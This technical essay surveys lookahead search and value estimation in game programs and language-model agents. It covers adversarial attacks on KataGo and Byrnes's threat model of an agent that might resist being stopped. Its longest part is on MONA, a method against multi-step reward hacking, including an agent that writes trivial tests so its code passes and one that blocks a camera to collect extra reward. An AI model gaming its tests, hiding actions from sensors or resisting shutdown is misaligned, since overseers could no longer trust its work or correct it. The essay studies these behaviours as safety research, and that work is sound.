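A position is lost only if every move from it loses. To recognise a lost position, the search has to judge both moves correctly, so searching one half-move deeper raises the error from 10 to 19 percent. In a won position, it has to recognise only one winning move. In the forgiving game, both moves win, so the search misses the win only if it misjudges both, which happens 1 percent of the time. In the unforgiving game, only one move wins, and the error is still about 9 percent. Over several half-moves, errors build up in the unforgiving game and mostly cancel in the forgiving one.

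Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarise a 2010 study by Nau and colleagues that identified three conditions for the effect:

- Players have many moves to choose from.
- Neighbouring positions often have different true values.
- The evaluation has few distinct levels.

Monte Carlo tree search can also go wrong because it scores a move by averaging the values of the positions it samples after that move. In the unforgiving game, the share of positions that are good for the planner is 100 percent immediately after a winning move and 0 percent immediately after a losing one. Five half-moves later, the shares are 69 and 66 percent, because both players could have made mistakes by then. The gap halves with every half-move. A search that explores all moves evenly mostly averages deep positions, so it gives the two moves nearly the same score even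 if it evaluates every position perfectly.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that searching harder can make decisions worse when the search explores very evenly, then tested more ordinary settings. They used artificial games in which at least one move from a winning position keeps the win, and an adjustable "critical rate" sets the chance that any other move throws it away. At a critical rate of 1, every search version they tested made worse decisions with more computing time. At 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many moves and in searches that explored widely. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

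Chess programs have generally become stronger by searching deeper, although chess isn't especially forgiving. Using Stockfish to evaluate moves, Nguyen and Ramanujan found critical rates above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled. But the rates clustered near 0 and 1, particularly later in the game, so long stretches of play are forgiving. Neighbouring chess positions also tend to have similar values, which earlier work found could remove the pathology. Another likely reason is that chess mistakes often lose a piece within a few moves, so a deeper search reaches positions that are easier to judge. In the example above, by contrast, the error rate stays at 10 percent however deep the search goes. The 2010 study still found the pathology in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

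### KataGo and an opponent that looks for mistakes

An opponent can also select positions that a program misjudges. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained programs to do this against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The first attack used 0.13 percent as much computing power in training as KataGo had, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Even human amateurs could beat the attacking program, which won by getting KataGo to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use.

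A little search helped KataGo: when it examined eight positions per move, the attacker won 88 or 15 percent of games, depending on how the attacker's own search predicted KataGo's replies. This attack exploited the network that proposes moves, so we can learn little from it about errors in the value estimate. A later attack by the same team used large rings of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly judged to be safe. The later attack won most games even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. More search doesn't help much if the evaluation makes the same mistake throughout the tree.

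KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training and said it should now be partly resistant. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this kind of training and a different network design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defence, mostly with other versions of the ring.

### Verifiers that discard the right answer

Language models that solve problems in steps can use a verifier to score unfinished solutions. The simplest alternative is repeated sampling, where the model writes many complete solutions independently. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared the two methods on school and competition mathematics, using two 7-billion-parameter models.

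Their search generates eight candidates for the next step of each solution it is working on. A verifier scores the candidates, and the search keeps the best and repeats. One kind of verifier predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and the other judges whether each step is correct. The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right.

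With one finished solution, search usually won, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. With 32, it lost in every setting. The table shows its lead over repeated sampling on competition problems, using the verifier that predicts success:

| Problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Middle level | +21.3 points | −15.6 points |
| Hardest level | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
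| Hardest level, left out of training | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

Search did worst on the hard and unfamiliar problems, where it should have helped most. It also had an advantage in this comparison, because it generated much more text than repeated sampling for the same number of finished solutions, with about eight candidate steps for every one it kept.

Yu and colleagues trace most of the failures to selection. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches that used this verifier, there was a step at which the model had written at least one workable partial solution but the verifier ranked every workable one too low to survive. The surviving solutions often share their early steps, so one early ranking error can ruin all 32. Independent attempts don't share mistakes in this way, so if each has a 10 percent chance of success, 32 of them will include a correct one 97 percent of the time.

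Coverage is the right measure when something else, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can recognise a correct answer. A user who needs a single answer has to choose one, and the study doesn't test that choice. It also doesn't test larger verifiers or ones trained on more data, which might make fewer mistakes.

Two experiments made the search rely less on the verifier. The first chose partial solutions at random, favouring those with higher scores, which raised by 2 to 12 points the share of selection steps at which a workable solution survived. The second finished each partial solution once and scored the result with the same verifier, which raised that share by 2 to 6 points when the search used only the new score. Both experiments tested individual selection steps, so they don't show whether a full search would catch up with repeated sampling.

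A follow-up by Yu, Li and Wang (2025), *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, had the verifier estimate its own uncertainty and used this to decide which partial solutions to keep. With 16 solutions per problem, coverage on the school mathematics problems rose from 85.8 percent with ordinary verifier-guided search to 90.5 percent. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also reports that verifiers which judge individual steps are unreliable on solutions unlike those in their training data. Its method scores each solution several times with random parts of the network switched off, and treats disagreement between the scores as a sign of uncertainty. Like taking the lowest of ten value estimates, this can catch an inflated score only when the estimates disagree, so it misses any mistake they all share.

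## What estimates the future when a language-model agent plans?

Language-model agents click links, edit files and call tools, and each action changes what they can do next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such agents and describes many as largely reactive. A reactive agent reads what has happened so far, usually writes some reasoning, and picks an action. Before acting, other agents use a world model to predict the page, terminal output or reply that each candidate action would produce, and then score the predictions.

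### Foresight without a planner

A reactive agent can still take the future into account. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks makes it more likely to choose actions that led to success, so its preference for an action comes to reflect what usually follows. Suppose those preferences ranked actions by their optimal action value, Q*(s, a), the total reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. The agent would then act optimally, as the one-step planner does with an exact terminal value, but without simulating anything.

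The survey describes two ways to train a model to look ahead. The first teaches it to predict next states before it learns to finish tasks, so what it learns about them affects later choices only through its weights. The second teaches it to write predictions into its reasoning before it acts. Dyna-Mind, for example, learns to simulate several actions, compare the outcomes and decide. In its experiments, more accurate simulation went with more success at the task. An agent with no search program may therefore be planning in its reasoning text.

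### One decision, step by step

An agent that simulates explicitly has a terminal value that a designer can inspect. Holt, Luyten and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, use one prompted language model for every part of the decision:

1. The model proposes a few actions, for example four.
2. For each action, it predicts the next observation, the reward, and whether the task would end.
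3. It repeats both steps from the predicted states, for example until it has looked three actions ahead.
4. It estimates the long-term value of each final state. This is V̂.
5. The planner works backwards, scoring each action as its predicted reward, minus a small penalty for taking a step, plus γ times the value of the state it leads to.
6. The agent takes the action with the highest score, observes what happens, and starts again.

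One of their test environments is a text version of FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal and must avoid holes. Suppose the agent looks one step ahead, with γ = 0.9 and a step penalty of 0.01. The model gives the cell below a value of 0.8, because it seems nearer the goal, and the cell to the right a value of 0.6. Moving down then scores 0.71 and moving right scores 0.53, so the agent moves down. If the cell below contains a hole, the agent falls in and gets nothing.

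After each episode, the model writes down short facts it was missing, such as the position of the hole, and includes them in later prompts. On the next attempt, it predicts that moving down would end the episode, so that action scores −0.01 and the agent moves right. Holt and colleagues report that these facts contributed most of the improvement in their tests.

That result makes sense, because simulating with a model's existing information adds no new information about the world. It can only help work out consequences that were already predictable. If the model has no information about the hole, a deeper search will produce a more detailed plan that still leads into it.

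### What can score the last state

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, survey the scorers that designers use. The main ones are:

- **A prompted model.** The designer asks a language model, often the same one that proposes the actions, how promising a state looks. This needs no training.
- **A trained value model.** It learns from earlier attempts to predict whether a partial solution will end in success.
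- **A process reward model.** It scores the intermediate steps of a solution, in some cases only for correctness.

A score for the correctness of each step works as a stage reward, but the planner still needs a terminal value to estimate what follows. In algebra, a student can rearrange an equation correctly for a whole page without getting closer to solving it. Each step deserves full marks, but the last line should have no higher terminal value than the first. Some systems use a weighted sum of several kinds of score.

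A trained value model predicts the success of whatever policy produced its training data, so it can have the same mismatch as TD-MPC2's value network. Designers who prompt a model for a value usually don't specify who will continue from the state. "How promising is this?" could refer to a perfect agent, a typical person or the agent itself, and the state's value may be different for each.

How the planner combines scores also matters. Wei and colleagues recommend passing the highest score back up the tree when a reliable test gives a yes-or-no answer, as in programming. When scores are noisy, they recommend passing back the average to limit the optimizer's curse.

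### Following links in a knowledge graph

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that language-model agents fail on long tasks because step-by-step reasoning picks the next step that looks best. They tested this on questions answered from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. To find where a film's director studied, for example, an agent follows a link from the film to the director, then another to the university.

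For each question, the agent received a part of the graph that was sure to contain a path to the answer. It could also see exactly where each link led, so neither missing information nor a faulty world model could explain a failure. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing links:

- **Single step** takes the link with the highest immediate score.
- **Beam search** keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far.
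- **Lookahead** simulates two steps for each option and adds up their scores.
- **FLARE**, their own method, runs 16 simulations of up to three steps, considering at most eight options at each point. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores each one as a whole. FLARE averages the scores of the paths that begin with each action, takes the best action, and replans.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on three standard sets, averaged over four language models and two agent frameworks:

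| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

The smallest model, LLaMA 8B, beat the much larger GPT-4o in five of six comparisons when LLaMA used FLARE and GPT-4o chose single steps. In the sixth, it came within 0.1 points. FLARE uses far more computation per decision, but it also did better than beam search and lookahead with similar total computation.

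Two-step lookahead, which uses the same immediate scores as the single-step agent, accounts for about half of FLARE's gain over that agent. FLARE differs from two-step lookahead in depth, search method and scorer, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the benefit of having a language model score whole paths. The comparison also provides little evidence about judging a distant future. WebQSP questions mostly need one or two links and CWQ questions two to four, so a three-step simulation often reaches the answer.

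### Traps at the first step

Wang and colleagues identified "myopic traps" to find out why the single-step agent failed. A trap is a first link that has one of the highest immediate scores but leads somewhere much worse than another available link would. It may cut off every path to the answer or make the shortest remaining path much longer.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
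|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The definition of a trap partly determines the first row, because a link counts as a trap only if the immediate score ranks it highly, and the single-step agent chooses by that same score. The trap rates therefore show that the score is often misleading where traps exist, but not how often an agent would encounter a trap.

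The figures also can't apply to all the questions. On WebQSP, beam search chose a trap 70 percent of the time and reached the answer after only 13 percent of its errors. At those rates, it could have answered at most 39 percent correctly across all questions, but it answered at least 77 percent correctly with every model. The trap tests presumably covered only questions that contained a trap.

In another test, Wang and colleagues forced the first action. After a correct first link, all the strategies they compared performed about equally well, and after a trap they all failed. This is good evidence that the first choice mattered most on these questions. But few choices remain after the first link of a short path, and some traps make success impossible by definition. On a task with hundreds of steps, a correct start would do much less to ensure success.

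### What the three propositions prove

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument in their first proposition. For any fixed step score that ranks action a above action b, they construct an environment where a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward of M one step later. An agent that follows the score gets 0 instead of M, which can be arbitrarily large.

The second proposition extends this to beam search. Suppose the search keeps eight paths, and the environment has nine useless actions with a score of 1 and one good action with a score of 0. The search discards the good action before reaching the reward. A wider beam fails in the same way if there are enough useless actions to fill it.

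The third proposition shows that simulation solves the first environment, because the simulation reveals M before the planner chooses. Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, but their proof uses two rewards, so it needs H = 2 in the terms used here. With H = 1 and no terminal value, both options would score zero, and the planner would have no basis for choosing between them.

These results depend on choosing the environment after fixing the score. If the score equals Q*, the construction fails, because Q* can rank a above b only when a is better. Choosing the highest score at each step is then optimal over any number of steps. Wang and colleagues say they don't assume the score includes future rewards. The propositions therefore apply to scores that leave out the future or get it wrong. We can't tell from mathematics alone whether a trained model's preferences do either.

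A planner with a fixed horizon has the same weakness. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues put each reward one step past the end of the simulation. If every reward is worth R and an episode has T steps, a planner that looks k steps ahead and ignores everything later loses at least

R × ⌊(T − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With k = 3 and T = 21, it misses five rewards. A terminal value that rated the good branch even slightly above the bad one would collect all five. An agent can get its foresight from the step score, from simulation or from the terminal value. The propositions show that it needs at least one of them, but not that it needs a search tree.

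### When explicit search adds little

Some of the evidence against a general need for search comes from Wang and colleagues' own experiments. They also tested agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and acting step by step | 61.3% |
| The same with beam search | 66.7% |
| Tree search, carrying out the whole plan | 73.5% |
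| Trained by reinforcement learning, with written reasoning | 77.4% |
| FLARE | 77.8% |

FLARE did much better than the untrained step-by-step agent but about the same as the trained one. With 200 tasks per method, the 0.4-point difference is far too small to separate them. Wang and colleagues credit the trained agent with partial lookahead, which supports the idea that reasoning text can contain planning. FLARE's lead over the tree search that carried out its whole plan is only about one standard error, so the benefit of replanning is also uncertain here.

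Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, tested lookahead with a learned simulator instead of exact transitions. They trained a world model on more than a million recorded interactions with websites. At each step the agent proposes several actions, usually three. The simulator predicts the page that each would lead to, and a separate language model scores the predictions. The tests used MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks such as filling in forms:

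| Simulator | Scorer | How it scores | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | one page at a time | 63.8% |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | one page at a time | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | in pairs | 64.5% |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | in pairs | 65.5% |
| WebWorld | GPT-5 | in pairs | 67.5% |

Changing the scorer from GPT-4o to GPT-5 added 2.0 points, while changing the simulator from GPT-5 to WebWorld added 1.0. Scoring pages in pairs added 0.7. Monte Carlo tree search did no better than comparing the candidates directly. The 64.3 percent baseline has a standard error of 1.9 points, so even the largest gain over it, 3.2 points, would be only about 1.2 standard errors of the difference if the runs were independent. The results are consistent with a small benefit from lookahead, but they are too noisy to rank the scoring methods.

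Pairwise scoring has a sound rationale, because comparing two end states directly removes any error they share. But a comparison doesn't produce a value that the planner can add to the rewards along the way, and it can't show whether continuing is worthwhile.

The simulator helped more as a source of training data than it did in lookahead. Xiao and colleagues trained smaller agents on 8,000 example runs that it generated. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.4 to 59.3 percent on MiniWoB++, and from 9.8 to 20.7 percent on WebArena, a harder set of web tasks. These agents had more room to improve because they started from a lower level than the one in the lookahead test, but Xiao and colleagues still conclude that world models are more useful for training than for search during a task.

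Their simulator also tends to predict that actions will succeed. Suppose an agent considers three buttons for submitting an order and only one works. If the simulator predicts a confirmation page for all three, even a perfect scorer can't distinguish the working button from the others.

### Why the experiments disagree

The knowledge-graph tests favoured search because the planner could see exactly where each link led, the untrained agent's immediate scores were often misleading, and the answer was usually a few steps away. In WebWorld's tests, a learned model had to predict whole web pages, and GPT-4o needed only about four actions per task on average, so few early choices could have serious delayed effects.

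The claim that long tasks require explicit search is harder to defend for agents that write software. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes current systems that run reasoning loops for hours or days. Agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, often by reasoning, acting and reading the result in a loop, with no visible search tree. Long tasks therefore don't always require explicit search, though search might still help these agents. Li and colleagues say that deployed agents often get stuck in dead ends because their loops don't limit wasted effort.

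Mistakes are also easier to undo in software. An agent can edit a file, run the tests and revert the change, so it can often try an action instead of simulating it. A purchase or a sent message is harder to undo, so predicting the result first is more valuable. The tests described here may understate that value because they mostly measure success on tasks where a failure has no consequences beyond the task itself.

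Wei and colleagues find that tree search works best when something can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and programming. Studies in those areas commonly report gains of 10 to 40 percent over generating a single answer. Gains in open-ended writing are usually small. Search can worsen results when the scores guiding it are only weakly related to success, as in the earlier tests where verifier-guided search did worse than repeated sampling.

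### A tree without a value estimate

Li and colleagues measured the value estimate's contribution separately. Their method, Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT), answers questions that require several Wikipedia searches, under a limit on the number of searches and the amount of text the agent can write. The same language model proposes each step and then scores the progress. The agent continues if the score rises and tries a different approach otherwise. Once the score passes a threshold, the agent writes an answer, and it can then explore other branches until the budget runs out.

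The agent randomly chooses which branch to extend, with probability proportional to V^(1/r), where V is the branch's value and r is the fraction of the budget remaining. It explores widely when it has plenty of budget and concentrates on the branch with the highest value as the budget runs out.

Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using a 20-billion-parameter model with at most ten searches per question. The score is the share of answers that match the reference exactly, averaged over four sets of questions:

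| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts and a majority vote | 0.268 |
| Tree, choosing branches at random | 0.215 |
| Tree with value estimates | 0.309 |
| Tree with value estimates and budget-aware choice | 0.388 |

Without a value estimate, the tree search did worse than independent attempts because it spread a small budget over too many unfinished branches. Adding the estimate produced a gain of 0.094, which more than made up the loss. The estimate also determines whether the agent continues a line of thought or tries another, so not all of the gain comes from choosing better branches. The budget rule added another 0.079 without changing the scorer, which suggests that the same estimate can be much more useful in a planner that accounts for its remaining budget.

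With a limit of five searches, the full method scored 0.338, about the same as the 0.334 that majority voting scored with 20. Li and colleagues didn't compare it with other tree-search methods, so these results only support choosing a value-guided tree over independent attempts.

### A trained value model and a robot

Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with World Models*, tested a different combination on simulated robot arms. The agents weren't language models, but the study is relevant because it kept the world model out of the value function's training, which used only real interactions. The planner used the world model to imagine what would follow each candidate action and scored the imagined states with the value function.

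Search improved learning on most tasks, and usually helped most when used both to collect experience and to act during evaluation. A search depth of two generally worked best. Considering too many actions could worsen performance, which Dong and colleagues attribute to errors in the model and in the value estimates.

The planner combines the immediate value of an action with values from imagined states, which it multiplies by 0.2 at each further step in the best setting. With a depth of two and no intermediate rewards, the paper's formula gives the immediate value about 89 percent of the total weight. The remaining 11 percent can decide between actions with similar values, but it rarely outweighs a large difference. The search therefore mainly corrects a value function that already accounts for the future.

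### How accurate are a language model's value estimates?

A scorer is well calibrated if its scores match how often the agent succeeds, so the agent should succeed 80 percent of the time from states scored at 0.8. A calibrated scorer does not necessarily rank states correctly. For example, one that gives every state the agent's average success rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between states. Correct ranking does not require calibration either, since adding 0.3 to every state's true success rate leaves their order unchanged.

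If a planner always takes the highest-scoring option and all its plans have the same length, the ranking is enough. BAVT needs more than that, because it uses the ratio between values to choose branches. Suppose one branch is worth 0.6 and another 0.3:

| Budget remaining | Chance of choosing the better branch | The same, if the scorer adds 0.3 to both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 69% |
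| 25% | 94% | 84% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 98% |

Overconfidence makes this planner waste more of its budget on the worse branch. It can also push a value past the threshold for answering before the agent has enough evidence.

Li and colleagues say it is well documented that language models are overconfident about their own work. BAVT is meant to reduce this overconfidence by scoring only how much the latest step helped and adding that score to the previous state's value. Two branches from the same state then share any earlier error, which makes them easier to compare. But errors in the step scores can add up. If every step is overrated by 0.05, a two-step branch ends up 0.1 too high and an eight-step branch 0.4 too high, so the longer branch looks better even when both are worth the same.

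Li et al. didn't measure calibration or test their scores of relative progress against ordinary scores of each state. Wang et al. and Xiao et al. also report success rates for the whole agent, not how often the scorer's predictions come true. The value estimates improved BAVT's choices, but we can't tell from these experiments whether a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of success or something much lower.

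## Does a short planning horizon make an agent's aims short-sighted?

An agent that simulates only one step can still work towards something a hundred steps away, because an accurate value function already includes the distant reward. In the grab-or-invest problem, a two-step planner could therefore choose to invest without simulating the payment of 10.

The planning horizon limits how far ahead the agent simulates, but its value function can still count rewards that come after the horizon. Shortening the horizon makes the agent's choices depend more on the value function. A designer who wants the agent to disregard the distant future has to change the value function, for example by training it with a lower discount factor. A payment of 1,000 due in 100 steps is worth 366 today at γ = 0.99, but less than 0.03 at γ = 0.9.

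### Goals inside a learned value function

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects future, very broadly capable AI systems to work this way. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), he describes an agent with a learned world model, a learned value function and a planner. Programmers write a separate reward calculation, which trains the value function. The planner uses the value function to judge whether a predicted outcome is desirable, so the agent's goals at any moment depend on what the value function has learned by then.

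Byrnes's value function scores ideas as well as physical situations. If "inventing a better microscope" has a high value and the agent works out that this requires a smaller laser, then "inventing a smaller laser" should gain a high value too. A short plan for improving the laser can then serve the more distant aim of building the microscope.

Byrnes also expects the value function to diverge from the rewards that trained it. If programmers penalise an agent whenever they catch it lying, its value function could rate either lying or getting caught as bad, since both fit the penalties equally well. In another example, a programmer who cares about climate change trains an agent to do what the programmer wants, but the agent comes to value solving climate change for its own sake. It might then resist an instruction to stop. These arguments concern a design that Byrnes thinks likely and are not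 backed by experiments, but they explain why a short planning horizon would offer little reassurance.

### Approval in place of a learned value

If distant aims enter through the value estimate, a designer can try to control them by choosing where the estimate comes from. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose getting the estimate from an overseer.

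The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it scores well by doing something its designers don't want. The hack is multi-step if it needs at least two actions that wouldn't earn the reward separately, such as disabling a sensor and then doing something the sensor would have detected.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose the action a that maximises

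r(s, a) + γ V^π(s′).

MONA trains it to maximise

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

In MONA, the overseer's approval plays the role that a terminal value plays in a one-step planner. Under ordinary training, a later reward makes the actions that preceded it more likely, whether or not anyone understands how they led to it. MONA's overseer judges an action without seeing its consequences, and later rewards don't change that judgement. In *MONA*, an article that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that the agent's foresight should come entirely from a person's predictions. The overseer can take as long as necessary to judge an action, because approval is needed only during training.

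Farquhar and colleagues prove two results that match those for one-step planners. If the approval equals V*(s′), the agent learns an optimal policy. If it equals the value of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

### Which events the agent has a reason to influence

The paper's incentive theorem uses a diagram of causes and effects, in which arrows run from each action to the state it produces, and from each state to its reward and to the next state. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. In the diagram, this means a path of arrows runs from the action, through that thing, to a quantity that training maximises.

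The theorem compares the two kinds of agent at the moment they choose an action:

- The ordinary agent has a control incentive over the state that the action produces, every later state, and every reward from then on.
- The MONA agent has a control incentive over the state that the action produces, the immediate reward and the approval, and over nothing later.

The proof traces paths along the arrows of the diagram. Under ordinary training, a path runs from the action through each later state to that state's reward, and all those rewards count towards training the action. Under MONA, the later rewards still exist but don't count towards training this action, so no path through a later state leads to anything the agent maximises.

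A MONA agent therefore gains nothing in training by using one action to block a sensor so that its later actions get more reward. It can still gain by making the current action look better than it is, for example by misleading the person who rates it. The proof also requires that approval doesn't depend on later states. If the overseer waits to see what happens, the diagram needs an arrow from those states to the approval, and the incentive to block the sensor returns.

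The theorem covers what training rewards, so it doesn't guarantee what the trained agent will do. An agent can also set up a hack by accident if the first step looks good for some other reason.

### Tests that are easy to pass

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write ten test cases for a programming problem and then write code to solve it. The model had already learned to solve such problems, so they told it to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

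A second model rated each test for validity and correctness, but did not rate whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The two training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards the choice of tests.

The test rating had a tenth of the weight of the code reward. Suppose varied tests get the top rating and the code passes 70 percent of them. Ignoring the small penalties, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Ten copies of one trivial test also get the top rating, but the code passes them all, so the total is 1.1. Ordinary training therefore rewards the trivial tests more. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn 0.1 when the agent writes them, so it has no reason to switch to trivial ones.

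The ordinary agent was doing this openly after about 500 training steps. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The length penalty made this slightly more rewarding than sorting. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on a set of good tests that neither agent saw in training. The researchers trained each method ten times.

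The approval gave the MONA agent no reason to write varied tests either. The agent's better test coverage probably came from habits the model already had, which MONA didn't change and ordinary training removed. The experiment is good evidence that crediting later rewards to earlier actions caused the hack. It provides less evidence about whether approval can teach an agent a long task it doesn't already know how to do.

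### Two boxes, a hole and a camera

The Camera Dropbox experiment varies the horizon and the quality of the approval together. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row points at the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects this. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box, which lets it get both boxes into the hole.

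Each box earns a reward of 1, each step costs 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The second box can't cost more than 0.5 in extra steps, so the hack earns more whenever there is time to complete it. The designers' real preference is a reward of 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. If the intended behaviour took 10 steps and the hack took 25, the totals would be:

| Behaviour | Reward the agent receives | Reward the designers intended |
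|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Camera blocked, two boxes | 1.75 | −0.25 |

In the grab-or-invest problem, a short horizon did harm because the planner missed the larger payoff, but here the designers want the agent to miss it.

The researchers computed each agent's behaviour by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. The number of repetitions set the optimisation horizon, which is how many future steps counted, and it ranged from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). To create the approval signal, they found the best policy under the designers' real preference, calculated its value function, and added random noise.

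With noise-free approval, the one-step agent did what the designers wanted. As the horizon grew, agents increasingly hacked the reward by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. With noisy approval, agents with very short horizons often failed to get any box into the hole, and needed a longer one to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave strong performance without hacking.

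The rewards explain why a one-step agent is so sensitive to noise. One step closer to finishing is worth only 0.01, so the approval for a move towards the goal and a move away from it differs by just 0.02. If the noise on each is independent and normally distributed, the agent chooses correctly between the two moves this often:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of choosing the better move |
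|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 51% |

A longer horizon helps because the plan can include the actual reward of 1 for pushing a box in, which has no noise and is much larger than the differences in value between neighbouring states.

The experiment adds approval to the reward at every step, so a plan of several steps counts the same future more than once. The paper also gives a formula that avoids this by adding approval only once, after the last step, where a terminal value would go. The double counting could affect the results at middle horizons, but it can't fully explain the hacking at long ones, because the hack is the best policy over a full episode even without approval.

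Removing the approval confirmed that it had let agents do the task with a short horizon, since they needed a longer one without it. But agents without approval avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval, so bad approval can be worse than none at preventing hacking.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version with partly transparent boxes, where the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes the hack needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A designer could use this to choose a safe horizon, but would have to know the length of the shortest hack, which nobody will know in practice.

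A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, either. In a small example from the paper, a one-step agent collects 91 in total and a two-step agent collects −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce these totals. The one-step agent takes the better path by luck, since neither agent looks ahead to the third reward.

The researchers repeated the basic comparison with neural networks. Ordinary training again led to hacking, while MONA led to the intended behaviour. They then used MONA to train a network that always hacked, and the network unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new one needed to learn the task. This shows that MONA can remove the hack after an agent has learned it, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

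### Where the approval comes from

The approval in the grid came from a value function that already counted the second box as bad, which a real overseer does not have. Farquhar and colleagues rank the alternatives by how much they depend on outcomes. The most cautious overseer asks whether an action would help the overseer finish the task personally. In a looser method, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing how the agent continues. The researchers expect this looser method to be right more often.

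An overseer can also get predictions from a research team or a prediction market. But traders might notice that an agent is about to hack its reward and correctly predict a high score, leading the overseer to approve the hack unknowingly. In the extreme case, an overseer who calculates approval from the rewards the agent later receives has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiments, hacking returned when approval came from simulated outcomes.

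Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, published in March, tested approval learned from data. One classifier estimated the chance that a given action would be part of the intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it would be part of a hack. The approval was the first number minus the second. Heath compared the best result with figures from the neural-network data that the original team had released:

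| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. That agent neither hacked nor completed the task in about 88 percent of cases, and an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole is unlikely to get two in. It also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that longer training might produce either a competent agent or a hacking one.

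The classifiers also needed examples labelled as hacks. MONA's main attraction is that it should work when the overseer can't recognise a hack, and neither the ideal approval nor Heath's learned approval tests that. The test-writing experiment comes closer, because the model that rated the tests never checked for the hack.

### Does good approval bring back the danger?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned this kind of training in 2020. He argued that if training looks only one step ahead, a useful approval signal has to estimate how each action will affect outcomes many steps later. The signal is then an estimate of long-run value, and training on it has the same dangers as training on long-run reward.

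Part of the argument is mathematical. Any approval function A is the optimal long-run value of actions for some reward function, namely

R(s, a, s′) = A(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of A(s′, a′).

An agent that maximises the discounted sum of R has the same best policy as an agent that maximises A one step at a time. In the grab-or-invest problem, accurate approval is 7.29 for investing and 8.1 for continuing on the next step. The formula for R gives 7.29 − 0.9 × 8.1 = 0, which is the original reward for the first step of investing.

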